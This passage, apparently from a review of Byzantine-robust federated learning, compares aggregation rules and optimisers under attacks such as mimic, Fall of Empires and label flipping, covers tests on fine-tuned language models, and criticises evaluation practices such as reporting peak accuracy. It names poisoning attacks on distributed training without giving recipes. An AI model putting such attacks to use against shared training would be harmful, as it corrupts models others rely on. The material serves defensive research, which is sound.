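It also shows that accuracy under attack depends on the optimiser as well as the aggregation rule. With the same rule and worker momentum, accuracy under the mimic attack was 30% with ordinary gradient steps and 84% with Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the update of each weight matrix. Training lasted only 500 rounds, so part of this gap may reflect how quickly each method learns.

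### Larger models

Most of these tests use small image classifiers, but some recent ones use language models. *Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) using a method that estimates gradients from loss values and aggregates them with the trimmed mean. The worst attack lowered accuracy by only about 1% on SST-2 (sentiment), and by 7 to 8% on SNLI (logical inference) and TREC (question types).

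*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) tests its defence on a Llama 3.2 model with about 1.2 billion parameters, which learns to classify texts by topic. Both studies adapt pretrained models to classification, so their results may not carry over to training a language model from scratch, as strangers did over the internet with the 72-billion-parameter Covenant model.

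### Common faults in published tests

The MNIST table above gives each run's highest test accuracy over 800 training steps. A run that reached 80% and then collapsed to 10% would be listed as 80%, even though a server without clean data could not have identified the better model. Reporting the peak makes every rule look better, so the low figures are more conclusive than the high ones. A test of ρ should evaluate the model that the algorithm returns.

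*Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate defences, warns that simple attacks make a defence seem robust and recommends attacks designed for the defence in question. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, for example, the plain average after bucketing did as well as the geometric median or better under the milder attacks, and only stronger attacks revealed the difference between them.

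Some papers tune their methods in ways that a real server could not. The study of Nesterov's momentum used the learning rate and momentum that gave each method the highest test accuracy under sign flipping. A server does not know which attack is coming, and accuracy on data used for tuning tends to be higher than on new data. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* instead selects learning rates on validation data.

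An average over attacks can hide a complete failure under one of them. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, one of the competing methods reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Fall of Empires with 30% of the workers Byzantine. It reached only 12% under label flipping, although label flipping is only data poisoning and requires no knowledge of the other workers.

Overall accuracy can hide failures too, and *Decoding FL Defenses* recommends reporting results for each class and each worker. With Muon and ResNet-18, an attack that adapts its direction lowered average accuracy from 88% to 74% and accuracy on the worst class from 72% to 25%. The honest loss is also an average, so a small ρ does not rule out a large loss for one honest worker. If every loss is non-negative, the guarantee implies only that each honest worker's expected loss is at most (n − f)(ℒ* +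 ρ).
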